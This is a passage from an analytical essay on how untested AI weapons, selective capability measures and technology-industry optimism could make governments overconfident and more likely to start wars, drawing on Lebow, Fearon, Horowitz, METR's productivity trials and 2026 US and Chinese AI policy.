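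Motives other than overconfidence can also lead rulers to start wars that they lose. In *Explaining the Irrationality of War*, Mann describes the Song dynasties of China (960–1279). The first Song emperor tested his enemies cautiously before attacking them in force. His successors started six offensive wars, of which they lost four, won one and fought one to a costly draw. Mann attributes these failures to several causes, including an emperor's excessive ambition, a desire to recover lost territory, conflicts at home and badly chosen allies. Only excessive ambition resembles overconfidence, and even an ambitious emperor may have wanted the prize more without overestimating his chances of winning it.

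Lebow examined both the decisions and the results in 88 uses of force between states since 1945, including interventions that governments did not call wars, and found miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. Leaders misjudged their opponents' strength or resolve, and many planned only the opening stage and had no alternative if it failed. Some of these errors were overconfidence, but others were mistakes about an enemy's intentions or a failure to think ahead.

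Lebow's data, like Van Evera's list, leave out the crises that ended peacefully, so they cannot show how much more likely miscalculation makes war. He acknowledges that miscalculation can also prevent war when leaders exaggerate an enemy's strength and hold back, as the British and French did in 1938, but he did not study this effect.

Lebow's cases also raise a problem for the bargaining model, in which each government estimates its chances of winning. In many of them, he found no evidence that the leaders who started the fighting had tried to work out the balance of power. He thinks that some avoided a serious assessment because they needed to succeed and did not want the anxiety that an honest answer would bring. Such a leader simply assumes that force will work and may never have asked anyone to test that assumption, so his advisers have no inflated estimate to correct.

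Lebow also found that leaders often had access to the information they lacked but ignored it. This supports explanations based on bias over those based on secrets. However, he judged in hindsight which warnings should have mattered, and a warning that looks obvious now may have been one of many contradictory reports at the time.

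## Untested AI capabilities and expectations of victory

Many of the leaders in Lebow's cases ignored available information, but with a new weapon, such information may not exist. People improve their estimates by comparing their predictions with what happens, and they cannot do this with a weapon that has never faced a capable enemy.

Suppose planners are as confident in a new AI targeting system as if they had seen it succeed in nine of ten attacks, but against a real enemy it would succeed only 60 per cent of the time. Without any real attacks, their estimate of its success rate would stay at 90 per cent. After ten real attacks with six successes, they would have 15 successes in 20, including the ten imagined attacks, and would lower their estimate to 75 per cent. After a hundred real attacks with 60 successes, it would be about 63 per cent.

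A lack of feedback allows existing overconfidence to persist, whether that overconfidence comes from positive illusions, pride in an expensive weapon or the forecasts of the company that sold it. It does not by itself create overconfidence, because feedback would also correct planners who started out too pessimistic.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes how expectations of a new technology usually change. At first, people expect more of it than it can do. Accidents and disappointments then make them trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance. Some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through the early hype. People can overestimate a weapon for years if no war exposes its faults.

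### Tests without an enemy

Armed forces try to make up for the lack of combat experience with trials and simulations. These show how a system performs under conditions the testers chose, but in war the enemy chooses many of the conditions.

Suppose software recognises 95 per cent of missile launchers and mistakes 5 per cent of other vehicles for launchers. Its developers test it on 500 launchers and 500 trucks. It correctly flags 475 launchers and wrongly flags 25 trucks, so 95 per cent of its alarms are right. In the war, the enemy has 20 launchers among 2,000 other vehicles. The software finds 19 launchers but also flags 100 other vehicles, so only 16 per cent of its alarms are right. The share falls because launchers are much rarer than in the test, even though the software's error rates are the same and the enemy hasn't yet tried to fool it with decoys.

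Horowitz gives the example of software that would detect a nuclear attack. Developers have no large set of data from real attacks to train it on, so they would have to use simulated data, which makes faults more likely.

Some faults appear only in combat. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz attributes such incidents to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. Even combat gives limited feedback if the enemy is weak. Using AI to help choose targets in Iran in 2026 could teach American forces little about fighting an enemy that can jam their communications or attack their satellites.

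### An enemy who adapts

Lessons from fighting a capable enemy go out of date because the enemy adapts too. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that both sides in Ukraine have answered drones with jamming and simple netting. The more a system helps one side, the harder the other tries to defeat it. Current AI solves difficult problems but sometimes fails at basic ones, so he thinks a military AI might well have blind spots that an enemy could find, especially at first.

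Suppose AI-guided drones reach their targets 70 per cent of the time in the first month of a war, and the enemy's countermeasures cut that rate by a fifth every month. Six months later the rate is 18 per cent. A leader whose optimism about the drones leads him to expect victory in the first month can ignore this decline, so he has less reason to question his optimism.

A past victory can mislead a leader as well. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, but Weisiger notes that the plan was a great gamble. If Allied commanders had realised sooner where the main attack was coming, they could have encircled the advancing army. Suppose a leader thinks it equally likely that his method of attack wins 80 per cent of the time or only 40 per cent. One victory should raise his estimate of his chance of winning next time from 60 to 67 per cent, and only against a similar enemy. Hitler drew a much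 stronger conclusion and invaded the Soviet Union the next summer, expecting another quick victory and sending his troops without winter coats.

### The promise of a quick victory

In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon argues that wars often occur when an attacker thinks it has mastered a new technology before its enemy and can therefore win quickly. Hitler's invasion is one of his examples. He warns that AI may be especially likely to encourage such confidence, because it could speed up fighting and seem to offer a way to kill or cut off the enemy's leaders at the start.

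Strategic bombing is another of O'Hanlon's examples. Before the Second World War, the Italian Giulio Douhet and the American Billy Mitchell thought bombing would quickly terrorise a population into submission. They had very little experience to go on. Germany's bombing of Britain and the much heavier Allied bombing of Germany did not have that effect.

O'Hanlon acknowledges that quick victories sometimes happen, and that some governments go to war without expecting one. His examples show that governments have repeatedly put too much faith in new technologies, including ones as different as Germany's railways in 1914 and American helicopters in Vietnam. Because the examples are mostly wars that went badly for the attacker, they cannot show how often such faith is misplaced.

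In Iraq in 2003, the United States was largely right about its new technology but expected too much from it. According to O'Hanlon, the Bush administration hoped that "shock and awe" from precision weapons would lead to a "cakewalk". Kenneth Adelman, an outside adviser to the Pentagon, had predicted a "cakewalk" in a newspaper article in February 2002, arguing in part that American forces had become much stronger since they beat Iraq in 1991.

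Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States had used precision weapons there in 1991, in Kosovo in 1999 and in Afghanistan in 2001. Those wars were good evidence about how the weapons would perform against the Iraqi army, and American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, but they were poor evidence about whether a small force could keep order among some 25 million people after their government collapsed. The administration let success in battle raise its confidence about keeping order. Weisiger argues that a lack of military capacity was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Iraq.

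Iraqi secrecy does not fully explain this error. In February 2003 the American army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, told Congress that the occupation might need several hundred thousand soldiers. The deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, publicly dismissed his figure. Both men served the same government, and Shinseki based his view partly on experience of peacekeeping in the Balkans, which was not secret.

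Technology was only one source of the optimism. Some officials also expected Iraqis to welcome the invaders, and the administration's stated reason for the war was fear of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. But precision weapons made a small invasion force seem sufficient. A small, quick war looked cheap, so there were fewer settlements the administration would have preferred to war.

### Choosing a measure of who is ahead

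Governments cannot observe how a future war with AI would go, so they must rely on what they can measure. In 2026 analysts published many comparisons of American and Chinese AI, and the results differed widely.

Some researchers have compared AI computing capacity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, and compares it with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), also from Epoch AI, reports where the world's AI computing capacity has gone since 2022. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) compares the power capacity of Chinese and American data centres.

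Others estimated China's lag by comparing AI models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed. The gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore a rough measure of China's lag behind the United States. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model on a general index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar comparison for cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes Epoch AI's average lag for general ability.

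| What the analysts compared | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A leading Chinese AI data centre with the world's largest | About 7 per cent of its computing capacity | Cottier and Bye |
| Share of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 | United States 72 per cent, China about 10 per cent | Bogaart and colleagues |
| Power capacity of data centres | United States 56 gigawatts, China over 24 | Everlyn and colleagues |
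| Open-weight models' general ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days behind | Raschka |
| Open-weight models' general ability, Epoch AI's average | About four months behind | Mozilla |
| Open-weight models' cybersecurity skills | Six to seven months behind | Barry |

An American official who wants to feel secure could cite the data centre, or the forecast in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing capacity as Nvidia. A Chinese official could cite the 93 days, or the gap of only 64 days when the same Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was released in November. He could also cite China's huge expansion of its power supply, which *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests could help China catch up.

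Each measure is also uncertain. Cottier and Bye's 90 per cent range for the Chinese data centre runs from less than half to almost twice their central estimate. Everlyn and colleagues report that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The choice of test also matters, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider it a mistake to measure all past models on one fixed set of benchmarks.

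Two governments that choose different measures from the same list can disagree enough to rule out a settlement. Suppose A's true chance of winning the war over the province is 60 per cent, and five published measures each estimate that chance with independent, random errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. If A relies on the measure most favourable to itself, it will on average put its chance at about 72 per cent. If B does the same, it will put its own chance at about 52 per cent. The two estimates add up to 123 per cent before rounding. If war would cost each side 10 per cent of the province's value, A will insist on about 62 per cent of that value and B will concede only about 58 per cent. If both had averaged the five measures, they would have agreed on roughly 60 per cent and could have settled.

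This resembles the strategist's curse, except that each government picks a measure because it flatters its own side. The teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania similarly chose different districts for comparing pay. A leader who wanted a flattering measure could easily find one among the figures for 2026, but those figures are not evidence that American or Chinese leaders actually choose their measures this way.

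A lead in AI may also be a poor guide to who would win a war. Horowitz thinks leading in a technology is less than half of what turns it into military power, since armed forces must also work out how to use it. This gives the side that is behind another reason for confidence, because it may believe it will use AI better.

### A strike that nobody can rehearse

The most dangerous hope for AI is that it could let one nuclear power disarm another. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses this among other possible effects of a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its papers use several definitions of AGI, most of which describe AI that can do a wide range of important tasks at least as well as people. RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania,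 commissioned the papers.

James Fearon, whose bargaining model assumes rational states, argues in his chapter that AGI would not make a disarming strike reliable. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand.

Testing the parts of a strike separately would not be enough to show that the whole would work. Suppose a strike has 1,000 steps, all of which must succeed, and failures are independent. If each step is 99.9 per cent reliable, the strike succeeds 37 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if each step is 99.99 per cent reliable. To tell these two cases apart, planners would have to try each step thousands of times against an enemy trying to stop them. Some failures might not matter, as Fearon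 allows, but a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities.

AI could simulate the strike, but Fearon points out that the simulations would depend on many assumptions. It would be very hard to tell whether the forecasts had improved or had become "highly misleading" without real cases to check them against. A more detailed simulation might therefore increase a leader's confidence without making the leader's expectations more accurate.

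The other side could also respond by using decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks or hiding weapons where missile defences would not stop them. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon concedes that his argument would fail if AGI could control people's minds, but he considers this fanciful.

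Fearon is less reassuring about smaller wars. Azerbaijan adopted drones quickly, which helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that AI would generally favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves when they cross open ground. But an attacker could guess differently, and both sides might then expect AI to help them more than it helped the enemy.

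### Beliefs about AI that does not yet exist

A weapon can affect the risk of war even if it would never work. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close AGI is or what it could do. He is mainly concerned with preventive attack, in which a state tries to stop a rival's progress by striking its data centres, chip factories or researchers.

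Mutual optimism requires two governments, A and B, to disagree about the balance of power, for example because A thinks its AI is powerful and B thinks it is worthless. If both overrate A's AI equally, they still agree about the balance and can settle.

A shared exaggeration about the future is more dangerous. If both governments believe that AGI will soon make A overwhelmingly strong, B may attack now because it fears the terms A will demand later. This is Fearon's commitment problem, driven here by exaggerated fear of a rival. B is also overconfident if it overestimates what its attack would achieve. A cyberattack or an act of sabotage may seem to require few resources and carry little risk, and Mueller notes that such an attack can be tempting even with little chance of success. But a small attack would probably not stop the American AI industry, which is large and spread out, and a large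 attack could start a major war.

Mueller advises the United States not to oversell AGI's military potential while leading the race to develop it. He doubts the government could do much to moderate expectations, because companies seeking investment have more influence over those expectations.

Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI exists, when states are unsure what their rivals have. Satellites can count missile silos, but much of the progress in AI is in data, code and private computing clusters that outsiders cannot easily assess. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to repeated crises. She argues that fast development could be safer than slow if governments could follow one another's progress. AGI might then help them anticipate how a rival would interpret their actions.

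Miles Brundage disagrees with Kreps about speed because he expects competitors to cut corners on safety. The two also differ on timing. Writing in 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. If two specialists with the same public evidence can differ this much, two governments can too. Kreps's proposal depends on openness, which she admits a state hoping for an advantage might refuse.

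### What a rival cannot know

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government but are withholding their methods and when exactly they found the weaknesses. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

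A foreign government that does not know the methods behind the discovery may misjudge what the United States can now do, even if it reasons perfectly, because those methods are private information. Someone who knows every technical detail could still be biased in believing that the discovery would win a war.

The companies presented their findings as a problem for defenders to fix. A hypothetical example shows what changes when a capability is kept secret. Suppose state A can secretly read some of state B's messages, which raises A's chance of winning a war from 60 to 65 per cent. B doesn't know this and still puts its own chance at 40 per cent, so the two estimates add up to 105 per cent. If war would cost each side 10 per cent of what is in dispute, A and B can settle on any division that gives A between 55 and 70 per cent.

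Now suppose A's leader believes that the secret raises his chance of winning to 90 per cent. He insists on 80, but B would concede at most 70, so they cannot settle. If B learned the secret, it would concede up to 75, which is still too little. The remaining disagreement comes from the leader's bias.

He has at least two reasons to doubt that the advantage is so large. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others might find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. The enemy can also switch to newer cryptographic standards, as both companies plan to do with their own systems by mid-2027.

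In his argument about nuclear weapons, Fearon had suggested protecting military communications with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. The announced discovery shows that widely used encryption can have unknown weaknesses, but the printed codes do not depend on the same mathematics.

### When untested weapons make leaders cautious

Untested weapons can also discourage war. Horowitz notes that armed forces are often conservative about new technology because they want systems that work. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to newer models that were already effective. Mueller expects leaders to avoid war when they know they are taking a large risk. Fearon writes that the threat of cyberattack could be "a mild force for peace". His reason is that a commander who cannot tell whether an enemy has penetrated his systems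 will be less sure that any complex operation will work. He thinks this depends on both sides having roughly equal cyber abilities.

An unproven weapon can make some leaders bold and others cautious. Douhet and Mitchell believed bombing would bring an attacker quick victory, but in 1938 a similar belief made British and French leaders afraid to fight Germany.

Overconfidence can cause wars even if governments are too pessimistic as often as they are too optimistic, because pessimism in one crisis cannot undo a war that optimism has caused in another. Suppose a war costs each side 10 per cent of the stake, and each government makes a random, independent error in judging its chance of winning, with the errors averaging zero. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the two sides' combined overestimate exceeds the combined costs in only about one crisis in 430. If a new technology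 triples the errors, this happens in about one crisis in six.

Greater caution would reduce this danger. If uncertainty about the new technology made each government treat a war as costing 15 per cent of the stake instead of 10, about one crisis in 13 would have no acceptable settlement. That is less than half the rate at 10 per cent, but still far higher than before the new technology arrived. The benefit also depends on leaders recognising how uncertain they are, which overprecise leaders often fail to do.

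## Optimism in technology companies and how it reaches governments

A government that has never seen an AI weapon used against a capable enemy may base its expectations on what AI experts say, and most of those experts build or sell AI. Their optimism could reach a leader in four steps. Optimistic people are more likely to start and join AI companies, the companies gain by promising a lot, officials listen most to whoever promises most, and secrecy makes the promises hard to check. There is good evidence that optimists go into business, but much less for the rest of this path.

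### From a developer's belief to a leader's estimate

Founders of ordinary businesses are very optimistic. In a survey that Arnold Cooper and his colleagues published in 1988, 81 per cent of nearly 3,000 new American business owners gave their own firm at least a seven in ten chance of success, and a third were certain of it. In 1999, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo used a laboratory market to test a likely reason, overconfidence in one's own skill. Too many people entered the market when profits depended on skill, and the excess was greatest among those who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter.

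AI companies probably attract optimists in the same way, but this is an inference from other industries. In a survey of 349 technical workers by the evaluation group METR (2026), people at start-ups reported larger gains from AI than others did, which may reflect larger actual gains rather than optimism.

AI companies and investors clearly profit from high expectations, but it is harder to show that this changes what they believe. In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that AI would soon bring a decisive military advantage. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence alongside the essay. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) asks for tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back the company's Chinese competitors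 as well as the Chinese army. But a financial interest does not make a belief false or insincere. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also calls for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI models, including his own company's.

Choosing among sellers can make officials more optimistic even if every seller is honest. By the logic of the strategist's curse, the most confident bidder is likely to have overestimated its product. How often officials choose the most confident bidder is conjecture.

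Officials hear from technology companies directly. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that the Chinese Communist Party wants to dominate the most critical technologies. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced the Pentagon's AI initiative at SpaceX in January 2026. The Pentagon also planned to put Grok, a model from another of Elon Musk's companies, on its classified and unclassified networks. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, argues that the "Free World" must win the race to artificial general intelligence, much as Aschenbrenner had. The industry's ideas have reached officials and military writers, but none of this shows that those ideas changed anyone's estimate of how a war would go.

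The effect of secrecy is also conjecture. Outsiders cannot examine the companies' unreleased models or the Pentagon's classified AI projects. If those projects have gone badly, officials may privately be more cautious than they sound.

### What AI leaders have predicted

Amodei has argued since 2024 that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear lead in AI, even a temporary one. He wanted the coalition to use AI for "robust military superiority" while offering to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. *The Hopium Wars*, a rebuttal that quotes this passage, argues that racing China to artificial general intelligence would harm American security.

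Amodei's later claims are more vivid. He expects AI to become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI workers as able as the best human experts. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that if one country's military controlled these workers and other countries had nothing similar, the result would resemble a war between humans and mice. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines 100 million such workers, with 10 million assigned to strategy and 10 million to making drones. He writes that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

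In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead in AI to the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He says the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones because its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be equally decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI began to improve itself very quickly. He also thinks it likely that the leading country could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. Amodei is less sure. He worries that AI might find submarines or disable warning satellites, but says this may not be feasible. Neither explains how planners could test such an operation, though the difficulty of testing it was Fearon's main objection.

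Most of these comparisons assume a larger lead than anyone had by published measures. The swordsmen in Amodei's comparison are three years behind, but Raschka calculated that China's best open-weight model was about three months behind. Anthropic estimated the American lead at at least several months and hoped that better policy could extend it to 12–24 months. A gap of months is decisive only in Aschenbrenner's scenario of very rapid self-improvement.

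Many of these predictions are also warnings. Amodei writes mostly about what an authoritarian government might do with AI, and Aschenbrenner fears that China could steal American methods and catch up. The belief that AI will decide wars makes leaders overconfident only if they also expect their own side to have the better AI.

A leader who expects an enemy to gain dominance through AI may have a reason to attack first. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence based on this fear, called "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that saw a rival nearing dominance would sabotage the rival's AI project. Each side would expect this, so neither would race ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the threat of sabotage could slow the race but warns that it could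 lead to military escalation. If companies protected their systems well against hacking and sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with a missile attack. Leaders could then be overconfident that the war would stay limited, even if they were right about the AI.

Companies that sell weapons sometimes argue for AI weapons by saying they are inevitable. Schneider's *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* reports that Palantir, a large supplier of military software, has asserted that someone will build AI weapons and that the only questions are who and for what purpose. That is an argument for buying AI weapons, but it is not a prediction about who would win a war with them.

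### The Pentagon's AI strategy

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the defence department, issued its AI strategy and two related memoranda on 9 January 2026. Hegseth gave a speech about the programme three days later. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), advice to defence contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the programme as an agenda for working at "wartime speed".

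In the strategy, Hegseth called military AI a race that commercial innovation was accelerating, and concluded that "speed wins". He ordered the department to get new AI models to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. He also wanted AI agents to help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

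Hegseth shared the companies' belief in a race and in an American lead, but not all of their caution. Amodei had urged "great caution" with fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", which means AI systems failing to do what people intend. He also wanted models without company restrictions on lawful military use. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

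Officials can become overconfident by forgetting a forecast's caveats, even if the forecaster did not exaggerate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that very powerful AI will exist within three years, and a 60 per cent chance that, if it does, it would win a war for its owner. She puts the chance of both at 30 per cent. An official who remembers only that AI would probably win the war will put it at 60 per cent.

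The strategy contains no forecast of victory in any particular war, and parts of it could reduce overconfidence. Hegseth wanted constant experiments in the field, with feedback from users within days. This should quickly expose software that fails at routine work, though not software that would fail only against a capable enemy. He also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which the department must eliminate "blockers", which could mean testing faster or testing less. He ordered a funding review for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. An exercise could still compare units with and without AI, but commanders may be less willing to run the version without it.

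### Chinese expectations

The Chinese government evidently expected AI to matter in war. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as "on the horizon", but also said that the Chinese army "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries".

Anthropic reports in its policy paper that Chinese military strategists see "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout the armed forces, as a way to catch up with the United States and eventually overtake it. Anthropic uses this to argue for tighter export controls, so it has a reason to stress Chinese ambition. The paper also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who was alarmed by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model and wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

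If American and Chinese leaders each expect their own side to be further ahead in 2030, at least one of them is wrong, but both have a reason to wait rather than fight now. The danger of war is greater if one side thinks its lead is about to end, or if both believe in 2030 that they have gained the advantage they expected.

### Developers who misjudged their own tools

The best test of whether people who work with AI overrate it comes from software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI.

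Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. At that rate, a job that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes, while the programmers' estimate afterwards implied about 48.

The programmers had used the tool themselves and still misjudged its effect. One reason may be that each of them did a given task only once, either with or without AI, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Similarly, a commander who wins a battle with an AI system does not see how the battle would have gone without it.

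Machine-learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, predicted that AI would cut the time by 38 per cent. Economists, mostly from universities and with no obvious stake in AI, predicted 39 per cent, so their error was as large. Both groups could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast. The trial therefore does not show that people in the AI industry are unusually optimistic.

The tools have also improved greatly since then. METR (2026) reported a second experiment in February, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

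| Programmers | Change in time when they could use AI | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19 per cent longer | 2 to 39 per cent longer |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | 18 per cent shorter | 38 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer |
| New programmers, from August 2025 | 4 per cent shorter | 15 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer |

METR considers the newer figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helped most.

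*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall, but 12 per cent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that the programmers had some idea of where AI would help.

Self-reports remain much higher than these measurements. In METR's survey of technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Some of the difference could come from people using AI for things that are quick to make but not very important, such as an elaborate display of their data.

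The survey and the experiments covered different people and different tools, so the gap between their results does not measure overconfidence. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

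METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have overcorrected.

### Weapons that failed in trials

Software for writing code can be useful even if it often fails, because a programmer can try again, but a weapon may have only one chance to work. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported several failures of systems from Anduril, an American company that makes autonomous weapons. More than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software had failed during a navy test off California that May. Ukraine's security service had stopped using the company's Altius attack drones in 2024 after some crashed or missed their targets. Anduril replied that setbacks are normal when developing weapons.

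The company has a point, because a failed trial is useful if it makes people lower their expectations before a war. A failed trial is evidence of overconfidence only if someone confidently predicted success. A few reported failures also cannot show how often autonomous weapons work.

Some systems are too complex for trials to show whether they will work. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts his argument that nobody could test the software realistically before it had to work. Other military software becomes reliable because people repair it during use, and the armed forces had flown programmers to ships by helicopter to do so. A missile defence war would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short a time for repairs. The United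 States never built the full system, so no war tested his prediction. AI can now find and repair software faults much faster than people could then, but it would still have to rely on guesses about decoys that the enemy had kept secret.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Optimists about AI have often been right. In 2021, forecasters commissioned by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best AI model to score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems a year later, but it scored 50. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, ARC Prize had verified a score for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra of 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, compared with 70.3 per cent on the standard one.

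Rapid progress on a test shows that forecasters were too cautious only if they had predicted slower progress, as Steinhardt's forecasters had. Still, people who dismissed the industry's expectations as hype have generally predicted badly in recent years. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* joked that war "at machine speed" would always be ten years away, but by 2026 the Pentagon was ordering AI agents for planning and strikes.

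*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by Dubach, checked Aschenbrenner's dated forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. For example, Aschenbrenner had expected governments to treat AI as a matter of security, but the United States loosened its export controls. Someone can understand how fast AI is improving without understanding how governments will react to it, and war depends heavily on those reactions.

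### Being right about AI and wrong about a war

Suppose a war plan succeeds only if four things happen: the AI works as promised, the armed forces learn to use it, the enemy finds no countermeasure in time, and defeating the enemy's army brings the political result that the leader wants. If the chances of these are 95, 70, 60 and 50 per cent, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the plan has a 20 per cent chance of success. Even if the AI were certain to work, that would rise only to 21 per cent. A leader who mistook the developers' correct estimate of 95 per cent for the plan's chance of success would be wrong by 75 percentage points.

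Aschenbrenner's example of the Gulf War illustrates this. In 1991 the coalition had the limited aim of driving Iraq out of Kuwait, and better technology was enough to achieve it. In 2003 the United States had an even larger technological advantage over Iraq, but this advantage did not help it keep order after the invasion.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* gives reasons to expect a similar gap with AI. Commercial AI has done well where data are plentiful, situations recur and everyone obeys the same laws. Wars are rare, and the enemy tries to corrupt the data. The article also anticipates comparisons like the one Amodei draws between Marines and swordsmen. A machine gun would easily defeat an ancient army of spearmen, but a country whose economy can produce machine guns is unlikely to face an enemy who still fights with spears.

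Amodei answers that only comparably powerful AI could defend against powerful AI, and that the leading country could use its models to build better ones and extend its lead. If he is right, the enemy may not adapt in time. Whether he is right depends mostly on whether rivals stay as close behind as China was in 2026. Even with an overwhelming lead, a leader could misjudge whether the defeated population would accept his terms.

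### Evidence of a link to war

No study has shown that optimism in the technology industry led a government to start a war. The closest evidence comes from war games about cyberattacks. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at the Hoover Institution, ran games in which players faced a crisis close to nuclear war, with no clear way to calm it or win. Some received a new cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system. They were told that its effects were uncertain, but players routinely overestimated such weapons, which made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely. Players who knew little about nuclear strategy were more inclined to use the weapon and to strike.

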